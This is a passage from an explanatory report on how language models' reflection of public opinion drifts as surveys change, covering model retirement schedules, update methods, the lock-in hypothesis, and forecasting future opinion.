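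Opinion on immigration has moved much faster. According to Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025), the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55 to 30 percent in one year. The table adds the figure for 2026 from Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* and those for 2021 to 2023 from the news site Mahoning Matters. The last two columns show how far a model would be from public opinion if it had matched the public in 2021 or 2024 and not changed since.

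| Year | Want less immigration | Error of a model fixed in 2021 | Error of a model fixed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 0 points | |
| 2022 | 38% | 7 | |
| 2023 | 41% | 10 | |
| 2024 | 55% | 24 | 0 points |
| 2025 | 30% | 1 | 25 |
| 2026 | 29% | 2 | 26 |

In 2025 the older model would have been almost exactly right, and the newer one would have been off by 25 points. A model's age therefore predicts its error poorly on questions where opinion swings back and forth.

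The wording of the question may explain part of the swing. Gallup asks whether immigration should rise, fall or stay at its present level, and it links the 2025 drop to a sharp fall in illegal border crossings. Some respondents may have changed their answer because immigration had changed, even though their view of the right amount had not. A model that still gave the 2024 answer would then have outdated information rather than outdated values. The question about same-sex relations doesn't refer to current conditions, so this can't explain changes in how people answer it.

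*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds outdated facts by comparing a model's answers with a dated record, such as a list of a state's governors. To detect outdated opinions, researchers usually have to wait for the next survey wave.

### How long models stay in service

Developers limit drift by replacing their models. The table uses OpenAI's retirement schedule and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which list when models are retired from the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. Each model's start date is the one in its full name, which is usually close to its release date.

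| Model | Date in its name | End of API access | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

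At 1.9 points a year, a model would drift by roughly 2 to 5 points over these periods.

Models can leave consumer apps much sooner. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the date GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT, about four months after the date in its name. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains*, 2026). OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, written during the rollout of its successor, doesn't list GPT-5.5, which suggests that the model lasted only about half a year in ChatGPT.

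Commercial developers have thus replaced their models more often than the 2021 worry about retraining costs might have suggested. But a new version can use an older base model, so frequent releases don't prove that developers retrain from scratch each time. Users may also resist a replacement. OpenAI (2026) says it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, brought it back because some paying users wanted more time or preferred it, and retired it there in February 2026.

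Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies. The October 2026 paper *ChronoCulture* still tests Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. A company that builds a product on such a model can keep using it for ten years. If public opinion changed at the same pace as it did from 2010 to 2018, the model's answers would be off by 19 points by the end of that time.

A product can also change while its name stays the same. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations from three companies rate 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. For four of the five, answers given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers given on consecutive days. The larger shifts came from changes to the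 services that users had little or no way of noticing. On six days, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5's answers gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its ratings changed on exactly those days.

### Updating a model without full retraining

The easiest way to try to update a model is to put today's date in the prompt, but naming a year has little effect on models' estimates of public opinion. *ChronoCulture* asked six models to estimate survey results for an older and a newer year in the same country. In 80 to 87 percent of cases where opinion had clearly changed, both estimates were closer to one year's results than to the other's.

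*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* offers a possible reason. It is easy to change the year a model gives when asked for the date, but the same changes have much less effect on the year implied by its verb tenses. The researchers found that the two rely on different processes inside the model. They didn't test opinions, but if opinions also come mainly from patterns in the training text, a model could correctly state that it is 2026 and still answer moral questions as before.

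Web search can give a model new information, such as a fall in border crossings or the latest Gallup poll, so it should help most with estimates of public opinion and questions that depend on current conditions. It is less clear whether search changes a model's own verdict on a moral question. Vasilyev lists search among the possible causes of drift in the chatbots' ratings, but several other things could have changed at the same time. A direct test would put the same survey questions to one model with search on and off, but few such tests seem to have been published.

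Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on recent text. The experiment by Ahnert and colleagues with weekly tweets suggests that this can change a model's answers quickly, but it doesn't suggest that a developer could update views on hundreds of issues this way.

Renewed preference tuning can move opinions a long way, as Bhatia and colleagues found, but it is hard to control how far. If a developer retuned the same starting model every year, with a beta of 0.1, and each rater preferred the answer they agreed with, raters like the public of 2024 would move the model from 50 to 88 percent support for reducing immigration. Raters like the public of 2025 would move it from 50 percent to almost zero. Between the two years, the model's support would fall by nearly 90 points, while the public's fell by 25.

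Outsiders are losing the ability to try such updates on some commercial models. OpenAI is closing its self-service tuning platform, and even existing customers cannot start new tuning jobs there after 6 January 2027.

### Whether models could hold public opinion in place

Models may also influence public opinion, because people read what models write. Developers then train new models on text and judgments from those same people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make a population settle on a belief and become very hard to persuade otherwise.

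Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements of it and also consults the AI, whose estimate combines all the users' beliefs. Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on.

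Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. The group settles on a false value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and otherwise reaches the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With a million users, the weights would only have to exceed 0.001, although Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows.

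The result applies most directly to questions with a fixed true answer. Nobody can measure whether same-sex relations are wrong in the way the users in the model measure a number, and the model includes no movement that changes people's minds. But it does show how early beliefs could outweigh everything people learn later.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's beliefs and reported the summary back. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up close together near one end of the scale, even when they started out divided. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence. Language models playing people may also agree with an authority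 more readily than people do.

The evidence on real users comes from WildChat, which records about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts users mentioned, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three points when the chat site switched to a new version of a model.

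Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In an analysis that followed the most active users, all six measures declined after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred.

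A more basic problem is that the study measures which subjects people raise rather than what they think about them. If every user asked about abortion, the messages would look uniform even if half the users supported a ban and half opposed it. The drops are therefore weak evidence that models are keeping opinions from changing, and they don't indicate which period's opinions would persist.

How much the loop matters also depends on how often developers update their models. In an invented example, public acceptance of a practice would rise by 2 points a year without AI, but each year people also move a tenth of the way toward the model's answer. If the model never changes, acceptance stops rising once it is 20 points above the model's level, because the model's pull then cancels the yearly rise. If the developer updates the model every year to match the previous year's public opinion, acceptance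 keeps rising by about 1.8 points a year. Regular updates therefore remove most of the slowdown, as long as the model reproduces public opinion accurately. A model that preference tuning had pushed to 95 percent acceptance would speed up the rise instead.

Recent surveys show no sign of a general freeze in public opinion. Opinion on immigration swung between 2024 and 2025, when chatbots were already widely used. That rules out a strong, fast effect on this issue, but not a slow one on subjects that people discuss less.

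### Forecasting where opinion will go

A developer could try to predict the results of new surveys instead of waiting for them. Ghenis proposes using language models to forecast how public values will change, so that AI systems need not treat today's preferences as a permanent target. The forecasts would be ranges of likely future opinion, which he sees as a way to express uncertainty about values without first deciding which values are correct.

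His test covers 16 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as marijuana, the death penalty and social trust. A model gets a question's results up to a certain year and predicts later ones. Ghenis compares its forecasts with those of simple statistical methods, such as repeating the last result or extending a straight line. He measures the average error, whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall, and how often the true figure falls within the model's 90 percent range. The February 2026 preprint describes this design but reports no results, so it provides no evidence yet that the method works.

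The same-sex question shows how hard the task is. Ghenis's example prompt asks for the 2024 figure, which was about 55 percent. Repeating the 2021 result would be 7 points too high. A straight line through all six results in the prompt gives about 61 percent, 6 points too high. Continuing the rise from 2010 to 2021 gives 67 percent, 12 points too high, so a developer who trusted the recent trend would have ended up further from public opinion than one who kept the 2021 figure. Ghenis is aware of the problem and cites research on how social progress can provoke a backlash.

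A fair test also needs survey results from after the model's cutoff, since earlier results may have been in its training data. For GPT-4o, that leaves only the 2024 wave. Changes in survey methods may have affected many questions in that wave at once, so success or failure on 16 questions would be weaker evidence than it seems.

### Whether a model should follow current opinion

Liu, Kaneko and Chu assume in their comparison of survey waves that models should reflect contemporary opinion. Bender and colleagues give a practical reason for this, which is that outdated attitudes do the most harm to people whom society used to treat worse. If millions of people use a model for advice and writing, it also seems unfair for its defaults to come from a public that no longer exists.

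An outdated answer is most clearly an error when someone asks a model to estimate public opinion. A campaign group that asks what share of Americans want less immigration needs this year's figure, and an answer of 55 percent would be wrong in 2026.

The case for keeping a model up to date with public opinion is much weaker for the model's own verdicts, because a majority can be wrong. A model that followed the American majority in 1973 would have been up to date, but most people now think that majority was wrong about same-sex relations. A model that followed the public on immigration would have changed sides between 2024 and 2025. Vasilyev sees some value in judgments that draw on accumulated knowledge instead of immediate political events, and notes that it is unclear which group, if any, a model should agree with. Forecasting future opinion doesn't avoid the objection, because a prediction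 that people will accept something is no reason to think it right. Models that adopted the predicted values early could also help make the prediction come true.

A developer could reasonably keep a model's information about the public up to date while deciding separately, and openly, which moral questions the model should take a side on. The developer would still need to review that decision regularly, because people's views about which questions are open also change.

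A model that stays the same is useful for research. Underwood (2021), replying to Bender and colleagues in *latent spaces of culture*, argues that people often value language models as representations of particular cultural practices that they can study. A model from 2024 could one day serve as a record of its period if somebody keeps it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model. It has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point.
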